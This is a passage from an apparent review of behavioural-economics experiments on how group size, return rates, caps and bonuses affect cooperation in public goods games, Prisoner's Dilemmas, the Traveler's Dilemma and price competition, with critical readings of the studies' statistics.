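In almost every row, contributions rise with group size. These results are the clearest evidence that larger groups give more when the return is low, because they come from one procedure with real money and no missed rounds. Doubling the return ρ from 0.02 to 0.04 also had a strong effect, raising contributions by about 9 points in groups of 60 and groups of 100.

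Groups of 100 at ρ = 0.04 contributed almost as much as groups of eight at ρ = 0.25, which averaged 27%. Weimann and colleagues therefore reject the idea that large groups with tiny returns can't provide a public good. They are right that people don't give up from the start, since first-round contributions in groups of 60 and 100 ranged from 26% to 40%. But by the tenth round these had fallen to between 3% and 10%, compared with 13% in the groups of eight. Olson seems to have been wrong about people's initial willingness to contribute, but closer to right about how little they contribute by the end.

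Weimann and colleagues propose that people cooperate when it is obvious that everybody gains if everybody cooperates. They measure how obvious this is by the distance between ρ and 1/N, the return above which giving benefits the group. A group of 100 at ρ = 0.02 and a group of 20 at ρ = 0.06 are both 0.01 above 1/N, and they gave 13% and 12%. In most of their statistical tests, this distance, with an effect that weakens as it grows, predicted contributions better than group size, ρ or the total benefit of a token.

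An alternative measure is the smallest share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to earn at least as much as if nobody gave. With ρ = 0.04, 25 people must contribute, which is 83% of a group of 30 but only 25% of a group of 100. This measure predicted individual choices in the first round slightly better than the distance from the minimum did. Neither measure explains the Nottingham results at ρ = 0.75, where the distance from the minimum rose from 0.25 in pairs to 0.625 in groups of eight while contributions fell from 72% to 49%. Weimann and colleagues' measure describes how attractive cooperation looks at the outset, but not what happens between partners over time.

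*Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* (Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman, 2016) also points to a positive effect at a low return. In this online experiment, 1,110 people from the general population played in groups of 10, 40 and 100. At ρ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10 percent, a much smaller effect than among the students playing for extra credit. The effect emerged over the rounds and came from contributors giving more, not from more people contributing.

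These games leave out much of what Olson thought helped small groups. He expected small groups to succeed partly because some members gain enough to pay for the good alone, and partly because members know each other and can apply social pressure. In an anonymous public goods game, nobody profits from paying alone and nobody can apply pressure, so a group of four has neither advantage over a group of 100. The experiments show that larger group size alone doesn't destroy cooperation, but they can't show whether real small groups do better than real large ones.

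Group size may matter more when people have to organise. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let groups set up institutions that change the rules, for example by punishing free riders or enforcing a commitment to contribute. Earlier experiments found that this option helps small groups cooperate. In their study, the institutions almost never formed when group size rose from four to eight or twelve.

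## What happens to cooperation when a fixed benefit is divided among more people?

When a fixed benefit is divided among more people, cooperation usually falls. The fall is clearest in repeated games, when groups of four or more are compared with pairs. One-shot games show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker.

Besides the fixed-return and shared-benefit designs, experimenters have used a third, in which the benefit grows with group size only up to a cap. In each design, people start with 10 cents and can keep it or give it up. The table shows what each person earns under each design if everyone cooperates.

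| Group size | Fixed return: each gift pays every member 5 cents | Shared benefit: the other members split 30 cents per gift | Capped benefit: like the fixed return, but gifts after the tenth add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |
| 10 | 50 cents | 30 cents | 50 cents |
| 40 | $2.00 | 30 cents | 50 cents |

If nobody gives, everyone earns 10 cents in all three games. Increasing the group from ten members to forty therefore makes full cooperation four times as rewarding under a fixed return, but no more rewarding under the other two rules.

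### Four against forty, and two against eleven

Barcelo and Capraro tested the fixed-return and shared-benefit rules in one-shot games on Mechanical Turk, using the payoffs in the table. Each participant played one game at one group size. In the public goods game, people could give any part of their 10 cents, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they had to give all or nothing.

| Game | Group size | Participants | Cooperation | p-value |
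|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 62 | 39% of the endowment | 0.0002 |
| Public goods game | 40 | 66 | 69% of the endowment | |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 75 | 41% of people | 0.04 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 11 | 78 | 26% of people | |

The larger group gave more in the public goods game, where the share of people giving nothing fell from 48% to 21%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger group cooperated less.

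The Prisoner's Dilemma result is much weaker. The difference of 16 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 points. If one of the 31 cooperators in the pairs had defected, the p-value would have risen to about 0.06. Earlier research doesn't add much. According to Barcelo and Capraro, the two previous one-shot experiments changed the benefit or the cost along with the group size, so they can't isolate the effect of size. In one repeated-play experiment that kept both constant, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five cooperated at about the same rate.

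If cooperation does fall in larger groups, monetary incentives don't explain why. Suppose a participant expects 40% of other people to cooperate. She expects to receive 12 cents from them whether she is in a pair or a group of eleven, and cooperating costs her 10 cents either way. Her income varies less in the larger group, because a single partner gives her either 30 cents or nothing. Perhaps people expect less cooperation from a group of strangers than from one partner, or perhaps giving one person 30 cents feels better than giving ten people 3 cents each. Barcelo and Capraro did not measure expectations, so their data can't separate these explanations.

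They conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, and that larger groups cooperate more only when size also raises the benefit or lowers the cost. But enlarging the group always either shrinks each recipient's share or increases the total benefit, so calling the shared-benefit version "pure" reflects a choice to hold the total benefit constant rather than each person's share.

Their more useful idea is that the two designs are ends of a scale. In a public goods game, we can write B for the total amount that the group receives from one contributed unit. Each member's return is then B/N. In a fixed-return design, B grows in proportion to N, and in a shared-benefit design it doesn't grow at all. If cooperation rises with group size in one case and falls in the other, then some intermediate rate of growth should leave it unchanged. Nobody knows what that rate is. Barcelo and Capraro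 wondered in a later paper about a benefit that grows with the logarithm of group size, but doubted that ordinary participants would understand the rule. (A printed table of payoffs would probably solve that problem.)

### A benefit with a ceiling

Many real public goods provide only a limited total benefit. If a hospital needs 50 litres of blood after an attack, for example, donations beyond that don't help. Field studies of such goods often find that medium-sized groups do best. In the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, households that monitored the forest together put in the most effort in medium-sized groups. But real groups differ in many ways besides size, so size may not fully explain these results.

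In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tried to reproduce this pattern with the capped game in the table. They assigned 1,195 Mechanical Turk workers to one of 12 group sizes, from 3 to 100, with about 100 people at each size. Everyone chose between "Group A" and "Group B". If three people chose A, each of them earned 15 cents and everyone in B earned 25 cents. Each extra person in A added 5 cents to everybody's earnings, until A had ten people. With ten or more people in A, those in A earned 50 cents and those in B earned 60.

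Cooperation rose by about 22 percentage points between groups of 3 and groups of 15, according to the fitted line. It then fell slowly, by about 15 points, as groups grew to 100. Both trends are statistically significant (p = 0.0004 and p = 0.004).

These p-values overstate the evidence, because Capraro and Barcelo chose the turning point after seeing the data. They first fitted a single curve that could rise and then fall, and neither of its terms was significant. They then fitted two straight lines that met at 15, the group size with the most cooperation. Splitting any noisy series at its highest point tends to produce a rise before it and a fall after it. Twelve samples of 100 people with the same true cooperation rate would typically differ by about 16 points between the highest and the lowest. The rise is bigger than that, so it is probably real, but the fall is not bigger, and it starts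 from a peak that may itself be high by chance.

If the turning point had been chosen in advance, it would have been a group size of ten, because the benefit stops growing there and the theories that Capraro and Barcelo considered predict that cooperation should start to fall. But groups of 15 cooperated more than groups of 10, though the difference is of borderline significance (p = 0.059). Capraro and Barcelo suggest that some people may cooperate only when they expect few others to, or that the result may be a false positive.

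The slow decline is also puzzling. In groups larger than ten, a gift helps others only if fewer than ten other people give. If half of the members cooperate, the chance of this is 91% in a group of 15, 50% in a group of 20, 3% in a group of 30 and practically zero in a group of 100. People who cooperate to help others should therefore stop quite abruptly as groups grow from 15 to 30, yet the fitted line falls by only about 3 points over that range.

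Some participants may not have understood the cap. Capraro and Barcelo asked no comprehension questions, because the best choice for the group depends on what the others do, which ruled out a general question, and questions about particular payoffs might have steered people towards those examples. They argue that confusion can't have produced the hump, since people who choose at random pull every group towards 50% and make real differences look smaller. That is true of random choices, but people may also have misunderstood the game systematically. Someone who missed the cap would have thought that gifts kept helping everyone, and would have had the most reason to give in the largest groups, which would hide a steep decline. So the missing questions don't undermine the rise, but they make it hard to know what people in the large groups thought they were doing.

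### The same people at eight group sizes

Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) repeated the capped game in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, with a cap of either ten or twenty, but this time each person played at every group size. They recruited 200 Spanish volunteers for eight online sessions, one every two weeks, with groups of 40 in the first session and groups of 5 in the last. Participants saw no results until the end. Before each decision they answered four questions about the payoffs, and they saw the correct answer if they kept getting one wrong.

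Cooperation rose with group size (p = 0.014) and did not peak at an intermediate size. The size of the cap made no difference. In the published choices of the 107 people who finished, about 25% cooperated in groups of 5, 33% in groups of 25 and 35% in groups of 40. About half of the 107 never cooperated, and roughly one in twelve always did.

Pereda and colleagues give several possible reasons for the missing hump. The result for groups of 15 in the earlier experiment may have been an outlier, and without it the peak would have been broader and nearer to 25. People who play in groups of every size may also want to be consistent, but a hump requires some of them to switch from defecting to cooperating and back as group size increases.

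A simpler reason is that the cap rarely mattered. At a cooperation rate of 33%, a group of 25 contains about eight cooperators, and every gift up to the tenth would still have helped everyone. Only the groups of 35 and 40 would usually have gone past ten, and no group would usually have reached twenty. For most of the experiment, people were playing an ordinary fixed-return game with ρ = 0.5, which can't produce a hump. A cap that the group doesn't reach can't affect people who have realistic expectations of what others will do.

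The rise in cooperation with group size could reflect a decline over time, because everyone played in the largest groups first and the smallest last. A downward drift like the one among Gächter and colleagues' students would lower cooperation by about 14 points over eight sessions, more than the 10-point fall in Pereda and colleagues' data. The two-week gaps between sessions may have reduced such a drift, but the experiment can't rule it out. Dropping out is a smaller concern, because the 93 of 200 volunteers who did not finish had cooperated at about the same rate as those who did.

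### Two ways of enlarging the same game

*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs in one experiment. The experimenters assigned 820 Mechanical Turk workers to one-shot public goods games in groups of 4, 20 or 40 and gave each worker 20 tokens. In groups of four, they multiplied the pool by 1.6, so ρ was 0.4. In the larger groups, they kept either the multiplier at 1.6 or ρ at 0.4.

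| What stays the same | Group size | Return to each member (ρ) | Cost to the giver, per token | Received by all the others, per token | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 68% |
| Multiplier of 1.6 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 55% |
| Multiplier of 1.6 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.56 | 64% |
| ρ of 0.4 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 7.60 | 70% |
| ρ of 0.4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 15.60 | 66% |

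The version with a constant multiplier differs from the shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs 10 cents at every group size. With a constant multiplier, givers get back a share of their own token, and that share shrinks as the group grows, so the net cost of giving rises. A fall in contributions could come from this higher cost.

Groups of 20 gave significantly less than groups of 4 when the multiplier stayed the same, but groups of 40 did not, which Wu and colleagues had not expected. Incentives are almost identical in groups of 20 and 40, so they don't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues suspect that less cooperative people may have been more likely to abandon the study in the largest groups, but they have no data on those who left. It seems more likely that the difference is due to chance. Together, the groups of 20 and 40 contributed 59% on average, against 68%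 in groups of 4. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, so the experiment supports a modest fall in contributions in larger groups.

People in the groups of 20 also expected the other members to give less, 9.6 tokens on average against 11.5 in groups of four, and they were less confident that the group could earn as much as possible. But they answered these questions after making their own choice, so some may have been justifying it.

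The results with a constant ρ matter more because they come from a near replication of Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game. Both experiments compared groups of 4 and 40 on Mechanical Turk, with ρ at 0.4 in one and 0.5 in the other. Barcelo and Capraro found a rise of 30 points. Wu and colleagues, with more than twice as many people at each size, found a fall of 2 points with a margin of error of about 7, which rules out a rise near 30 points under their conditions.

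The conditions differed. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, each token was worth a 0.05% chance of winning two dollars, so the whole endowment was worth about 2 cents, compared with 10 cents in Barcelo and Capraro's. Groups of four also began at 68%, which leaves less room for a rise than 39% does. Still, the larger experiment gives us reason to doubt that group size has such a strong effect in fixed-return games. Gächter and Marino Fages, who compared groups of three and nine, also found little or no effect.

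Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,132 people, who could give all their tokens or none, and kept the multiplier at 1.6. Some participants knew that others would see their choice and could pick partners for a later task. Some knew that others could punish them, and the rest chose anonymously. Across all three conditions, 77% cooperated in groups of 4, 69% in groups of 20 and 73% in groups of 40. Wu and colleagues say that this replicates the dip at 20. But among anonymous participants alone, whose game matched the first experiment, they found no reliable difference between groups of 4 and 20 (p = 0.60) or between 4 and 40 (p = 0.93). This result doesn't confirm the dip, but it isn't evidence against it either, because the margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate fall.

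### Repeated games with the same payoffs at every size

Larger groups could also cooperate less in repeated games because cooperation is harder to sustain, or because people are less sure that the others will try to cooperate. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment that holds the difficulty of sustaining cooperation constant.

Their participants played in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. A player's earnings depended only on her own choice and on the share of the other members who cooperated. In the basic version, at every group size, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. This is a shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player has 10 and can pay 4 to create 8, split equally among the others.

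Each game ended at a random moment, after 60 seconds on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Because nobody knew when the game would end, cooperation didn't have to unravel from the last round, and players who cared only about money could sustain it. Suppose everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects for good. A defector earns 18 instead of 14 for a moment, then 10 instead of 14 in every later moment. Defecting loses money on average if the game is more likely than not to continue from one moment to the next. The chance of continuing from one tenth of a second to the next was 99.8%, so full cooperation was a possible equilibrium at every group size, and equally easy to support.

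Everyone always defecting is also an equilibrium, however, so each player has to guess what the others will do. A single defector ends cooperation for the whole group. If each of the other N − 1 players starts out cooperating with probability p, the chance that they all do is p^(N−1). At p = 0.9, that is 90% in a pair but only 43% in a group of nine.

In the basic version of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's calculation, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player believes the chance that all the others will cooperate is at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the probability that the game continues for another step. The table shows the lowest p that satisfies this condition for steps of a tenth of a second, as in the experiment's software, and for steps of one second, which is closer to how fast people react.

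| Group size | Lowest p, steps of 0.1 seconds | Lowest p, steps of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |
| 6 | 28% | 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% |

Cooperating is worth trying in a pair even if the partner will almost certainly defect, but in a group of nine only if a player thinks each of the others is about as likely to cooperate as not.

Cooperation fell with each increase in group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three also learned to cooperate, with their cooperation rates rising by 29 and 45 percentage points, respectively, between the first seven and the last seven of the 21 games. Groups of four or more did not improve, and they lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute of a game. Each participant played in groups of several sizes, so differences between people don't explain the result.

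Two other versions made cooperation less attractive, one by lowering the lone cooperator's payoff to 2 and the other by raising the lone defector's to 22. At every group size, people cooperated most in the basic version and least when the lone defector's payoff was raised. In that version, group size had no statistically significant effect, probably because cooperation was already low.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the fall to uncertainty about what others would do. They infer this by elimination, since the payoffs that determine whether cooperation can be an equilibrium did not change, and did not ask players what they expected. Other things also change with group size. Players in larger groups could see what share of the members cooperated but not who had defected, and they may have felt less able to influence the rest. In Barcelo and Capraro's one-shot games, nobody could respond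 to a defection, but the larger group still seemed to cooperate less.

The best additional evidence for the uncertainty explanation comes from a 2024 experiment by Boczoń and colleagues. They ran repeated games with two, four and ten players and, according to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, found similar effects of group size. Letting players talk improved coordination, as we would expect if the problem is that people don't know what the others will do. But promises may also make people feel obliged to cooperate, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty either.

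Players cooperated far less when they could choose any level between full defection and full cooperation than when they had to choose one or the other, and larger groups again cooperated less than smaller ones. Too few players were willing to go first, so the intermediate options did not help nervous players build trust in small steps.

### Does mixing the designs explain the conflicting results?

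*Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2025, is the broadest attempt to find an overall effect of group size. It estimates average cooperation from 229,528 participants and also uses 909 estimates from experiments that deliberately changed some feature of the game. People cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, but the effect of group size was inconsistent.

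Mixing the designs could produce this inconsistency. If cooperation rises with group size in some fixed-return games and falls in shared-benefit games, the average effect depends on how many of each the researchers include. Comparing only group sizes from the same experiment doesn't solve the problem, because one laboratory may have held the return constant while another held the total benefit constant.

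Adjusting for the conflict of interest helps, but it changes what the estimated effect of group size means. One measure of the conflict is the K-index, the gain from mutual cooperation relative to the gap between the best and worst payoffs. In Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game, the K-index is 0.50 with four players and 0.95 with forty. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 0.50 at any size. In a regression that includes both the K-index and group size, the K-index would therefore account for much of any rise in cooperation in fixed-return games. The group-size estimate would measure the effect of adding people while the K-index stays the same, which is close to the effect of dividing a fixed benefit among more people. Leaving out the K-index could easily change the estimate, even with the same data.

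Wu and colleagues compared the two designs directly, using both at the same group sizes. In groups of 20, people gave 70% when ρ was held constant and 55% when the multiplier was held constant, a difference of 15 percentage points. In groups of 40, the difference was only 2 points, even though the two designs' payoffs were further apart.

Differences in design can't be the whole explanation, because results also conflict within a single design. Going from 4 to 40 players with a nearly identical ρ raised contributions by 30 points in one experiment and had no effect in another. At Nottingham, larger groups gave more at a low ρ and less at a high one. Repeated play complicates comparisons further because people in small groups can influence their partners. A meta-analysis could separate these causes by sorting experiments by how the total benefit grows with group size, whether people play once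 or repeatedly, and how high ρ is in the smallest group. If mixed designs are the main problem, the effect of group size should become consistent within each category.

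## Do the Traveler's Dilemma and price competition show the same patterns?

The two games show broadly the same patterns. People claim less in the Traveler's Dilemma when the bonus for undercutting is larger, and sellers charge less when they have more rivals. A higher price floor should help sellers, but it lowers profits when there are only two of them. A high claim or price is weaker evidence of goodwill than a contribution to a public good, because a selfish player can also have good reasons to choose one.

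Defecting is not a dominant strategy in the Traveler's Dilemma. Basu explains in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (Scientific American) that when claims run from 2 to 100 and the bonus is 2, claiming 2 is the best response only if the other player claims 2 or 3. Against any higher claim, some larger claim earns more.

### Undercutting from 300 to 180

Suppose claims can range from 180 to 300 cents. The table shows what a player earns with a small bonus and with a very large one.

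| Own claim | Other's claim | Earnings, bonus of 5 | Earnings, bonus of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 299 | 300 | 304 | 479 |
| 298 | 299 | 303 | 478 |
| 180 | 181 | 185 | 360 |
| 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 181 | 180 | 175 | 0 |

A selfish player has no reason to claim 300, because claiming 299 earns more if the other player claims 299 or 300, and the same if the other claims less. If both players know this, 298 beats 299 in the same way, and after 120 such steps only 180 is left. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* calls this reasoning the "stairway to hell". The equilibrium is 180 at either bonus, because the steps are the same.

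The bonus changes how much a player risks by claiming high. If she thinks the other player will claim either 300 or 180, claiming 300 earns her more on average than claiming 180 when the chance that the other claims 300 is greater than k/(H − L), the bonus divided by the difference between the highest and lowest claims. With a bonus of 5, that chance needs to be just over 4%. With a bonus of 180, no chance is high enough, because claiming 180 against 300 earns 360, more than the 300 she would get by matching the other player's claim.

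### How claims respond to the bonus

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt let students claim between 80 and 200 cents, with one of six bonuses. The students played ten rounds with changing partners. The last column applies the formula above to their game.

| Bonus (cents) | Average claim, last five rounds | Chance of a high claim needed to justify claiming 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 4% |
| 10 | 186 | 8% |
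| 20 | 119 | 17% |
| 25 | 138 | 21% |
| 50 | 85 | 42% |
| 80 | 81 | 67% |

The equilibrium claim is 80 in every row. Students' claims were close to 80 when the bonus was 50 or 80 and near the top of the range when it was 5 or 10. A bonus of 20 produced lower claims than a bonus of 25, probably because the groups were small. Practice did not bring the groups closer together, since claims drifted up over the rounds at the smallest bonuses and down at the largest. Students seem to have been learning what their own group did and responding to it.

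Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found the same split in a game played once, with claims from 180 to 300 cents. When the bonus was 180, about 80% of participants chose the equilibrium claim of 180, and the average was 201. When the bonus was 5, about 80% chose a claim at or near the top, and the average was 280. At the high bonus, the participants who did not claim 180 must have averaged well over 250 to raise the overall average to 201, even though claiming 300 against someone who claimed 180 earned nothing.

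Game theorists also make high claims when the bonus is small. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013) describes an experiment in which Becker, Carter and Naeve asked game theorists to play the version with claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus of 2. Of 45 players, 38 claimed at least 90 and 28 claimed at least 97. The players knew the undercutting argument, so a failure to see it can't fully explain high claims.

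By the formula above, a narrower range of claims should have the same effect as a larger bonus. There is little evidence on this. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024), a theoretical paper, notes that experimenters have used various numbers of available claims, and analyzes a version with claims from 2 to 11 and a bonus of 2. In that version, the required chance of a high claim is 22%, about the same as for Capra and colleagues' 25-cent bonus, so we might expect middling claims. The experiments described here differ in their participants and sums of money as well as their ranges, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the range.

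In the usual game both players face the same bonus, so a larger one gives a player more reason both to undercut and to expect undercutting. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, separated these effects by varying each player's bonus independently. Raising only a player's own bonus lowered claims by as much as raising both. Raising only the other player's bonus lowered claims only among people whose own bonus was low. The other player's bonus doesn't directly affect one's own earnings, so it can matter only through what one expects the other to do or through concern for what the other gains or loses. The result suggests that people with little to gain from undercutting consider how tempted the other player is, while people with a lot to gain undercut anyway.

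### Two, three and four sellers

In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's price game, players choose a price from 2 to 100 and the lowest price wins. Most sessions had 12 students. After each round, the experimenters drew new groups at random and wrote everybody's prices on a blackboard. Two extra sessions with pairs had 24 students, so that players would be less likely to meet again and could not hope to build a reputation.

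| Sellers per market | Students in session | Average price, round 1 | Average winning price, round 1 | Average price, round 10 | Average winning price, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 49.6 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 41.8 | 23.0 | 49.3 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 37.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 24 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 44.1 | 24.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 26.4 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 30.1 | 16.5 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
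| 4 | 12 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 30.8 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 2.4 |

By the tenth round, winning prices were at least 20 in all four sessions with pairs and below 6 in all four sessions with larger groups. Eight sessions is a small sample, but if group size made no difference, the chance of all four sessions with pairs having the higher prices would be only about 1 in 70.

In the first round, however, posted prices in the sessions with twelve students did not differ reliably with the number of sellers. Winning prices were mostly lower in larger groups, but we would expect this because the lowest of four prices tends to be lower than the lowest of two. So the effect of the number of rivals came from experience, unlike the effect of the bonus, which Goeree and Holt saw in a game played only once.

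Sellers who learn what others charge have a selfish reason to respond differently in pairs than in groups of four. In the first round of the first session in the table, the twelve prices ranged from 10 to 49. If a newcomer's rivals were drawn at random from those twelve people, the most profitable price against one rival would be 38, which would win two times in three and earn 25 points on average. Against three rivals, a price of 38 would win only a quarter of the time, and the most profitable price would be 14. A selfish newcomer would therefore charge less than half as much in a group of four as in a pair, even with rivals drawn from the same people.

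### Why pairs can raise prices again

In pairs, prices fell at first and then recovered. The round-by-round averages below, rounded to whole numbers, are from the first session with pairs and the last session with groups of four.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, average price | 34 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 31 | 47 | 56 | 50 |
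| Pairs, average winning price | 30 | 27 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 26 | 34 | 38 |
| Fours, average price | 31 | 27 | 23 | 50 | 71 | 68 | 49 | 24 | 16 | 21 |
| Fours, average winning price | 6 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

In both sessions, some sellers started posting 100. A seller can win at 100 only if every rival also charges 100, so the price makes sense mainly as a public signal, which everyone could read on the blackboard. In the session with pairs, one seller posted 100 in round six. Two others did so in round seven, happened to be paired with each other, and earned 50 points each. The rest then raised their prices. The signallers gained little. For example, one of them charged 99 in each of the last three rounds and earned nothing, while the winning prices in those rounds ranged from 9 to 80.

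In the session with groups of four, signalling went further and then collapsed. Half of the sellers posted 100 in round five, but prices were falling again by round seven. If half of twelve sellers charge 100, the chance that four drawn at random all do so is 3%, compared with 23% for two, so a seller in a group of four who posts 100 will almost certainly be undercut.

A seller who always charged a low price did less harm in pairs. In the other twelve-student session with pairs, one seller charged 2 in all ten rounds, yet the next lowest price in the final round was 38. Because partners changed, that seller could ruin only one other person's earnings each round.

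Dufwenberg and Gneezy offer an explanation that assumes a little irrationality. Suppose a seller believes that everyone charges 2, except that each rival has a small chance of being a "noise bidder" who always charges 100. She can charge 2 and usually share a tiny profit, or charge 99 and win only if all her rivals are noise bidders. If the chance is 5% and she has one rival, charging 99 earns 4.95 points on average and charging 2 earns 1.05. With two rivals, charging 99 earns only 0.25 points and charging 2 earns 0.70. Charging 99 earns more than charging 2 once the chance exceeds about 1% with one rival, 9% with two and 18% with three.

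This argument explains why pairs don't settle on a price of 2, but it doesn't predict what they charge instead, and Dufwenberg and Gneezy don't claim that it does.

### Other markets with few sellers

Other experiments also found that pairs keep prices up more easily than larger groups. Fouraker and Siegel (1963) had the same two or three people compete repeatedly, and pairs cooperated more than groups of three. Dufwenberg and Gneezy found the same ordering without lasting partners, so the difference doesn't depend on rewarding or punishing a particular rival. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) had firms choose quantities instead of prices. Some pairs colluded, groups of three produced roughly the equilibrium amount, and larger groups produced that much or more.

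In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's game, the size of the effect depends on the measure. Over all ten rounds, sellers in pairs earned an average of 138 points in the twelve-student sessions and 74 in the 24-student sessions, out of a possible 500 if everybody had always charged 100. Sellers in threes earned 43 and in fours 48, but their maximum was lower because more people shared each sale. As a share of the maximum, pairs earned 28% and 15%, threes 13% and fours 19%. Groups of four did slightly better than pairs in the 24-student sessions because of a brief spell of high prices in the middle of one session and the slow start of the larger pairs' sessions. Pairs have a clear advantage in the prices they reach after practice.

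### Why a price floor can lower profits

When Dufwenberg and colleagues raised the price floor for two sellers, joint profits fell, although in equilibrium they should have risen. Raising the floor from 2 to 10, for example, should increase each seller's profit from 1 point to 5. With four sellers, raising the floor did not reduce profits, perhaps because prices end up near the minimum anyway.

The likely reason is that sellers lose more by leaving the equilibrium when the floor is higher. A seller who tries a high price while her rival charges the minimum gives up 1 point at a floor of 2 and 5 points at a floor of 10. In the noise-bidder example, the chance needed to tempt one of two sellers to charge 99 rises from about 1% to about 5%. A larger bonus has the same effect in the Traveler's Dilemma, where anyone who claims more than an opponent at the minimum loses the bonus. In both games,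 people seem to move away from the equilibrium when they lose little by doing so.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested a model in which people are more likely to make a mistake when it costs them less. It accounted for the high prices at the low floor, but not for the full drop in prices that the high floor caused among pairs. They found statistical support for another explanation, that people work harder to avoid a more "threatening" equilibrium. With the low floor, competition would leave both sellers with almost nothing, so they have a strong reason to look for something better. With a floor of 10, the worst case is tolerable, and sellers settle for it. This is plausible, but it was a supplementary explanation for one experiment's results, and would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the results of a new one.

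Chassang and Ortner (2019) report a similar finding from real markets. In Japanese procurement auctions, where firms bid for public contracts, they found evidence that introducing minimum prices weakened collusion. Their explanation is that a cartel whose members bid against each other repeatedly enforces its agreement by threatening a price war, and a minimum price limits how much that war can hurt them. Students who meet a new rival in each round have no such agreement to enforce, so the two findings don't confirm the same mechanism, though in both cases competition became more likely when it was made less harsh.

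### Goodwill, or a guess about the other player?

Goeree and Holt's results are consistent with selfish players who correctly guessed what others would do. Suppose the bonus is 5 cents, 80% of other people claim 300 and the rest claim about 220. A claim of 300 then earns about 283 cents on average, 299 earns 286, and the equilibrium claim of 180 earns 185. Now suppose the bonus is 180, 80% of people claim 180 and the rest claim about 285. Claiming 180 earns about 216 cents on average, while claiming 284 to undercut the high claimers earns less than 100. A selfish player who knew these figures would choose a high claim at the small bonus and the minimum at the large one, as most participants did.

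This doesn't explain why people expect high claims. If everybody were selfish and expected others to be selfish too, expectations would fall step by step to 180 at either bonus. So some players must be claiming high for another reason, or others must believe that they are. But a few such players are enough, because the rest can then claim high out of self-interest, which isn't possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

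A claim of exactly 300 comes closest to separating the two motives, since claiming 299 always earns at least as much. Rubinstein (2007), in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, gave the version with a bonus of 5 to nearly 3,000 unpaid people, mostly students. More than half chose 300, about one in six chose a number from 295 to 299, and about one in eight chose 180. The people who chose 295 to 299 took the longest to decide, as we would expect if they were working out how far to undercut. Those who chose 300 may have been generous, or they may have picked the obvious round number, since claiming 300 instead of 299 costs only about 3 cents when most others claim 300, and the money was hypothetical.

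Some choices in any such experiment are also mistakes. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) reports a one-person task with a clear money-maximising answer and no opportunity to cooperate. Many participants still chose something else after reading fairly standard instructions, and combining methods of reinforcing the instructions halved the number of these choices. Some high claims in the Traveler's Dilemma are therefore presumably mistakes too, though it is harder to explain claims of 97 or more by game theorists this way.

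### What is lost when every choice counts as "cooperate" or "defect"

Capraro and Halpern assume that each player expects the others either to cooperate fully or to defect fully. They admit that this assumption is "highly nontrivial" outside the Prisoner's Dilemma and say they adopted it mainly for convenience. They expect similar results from a weaker assumption, that players expect others to cooperate with some probability but may hold any belief about what those who don't cooperate will do.

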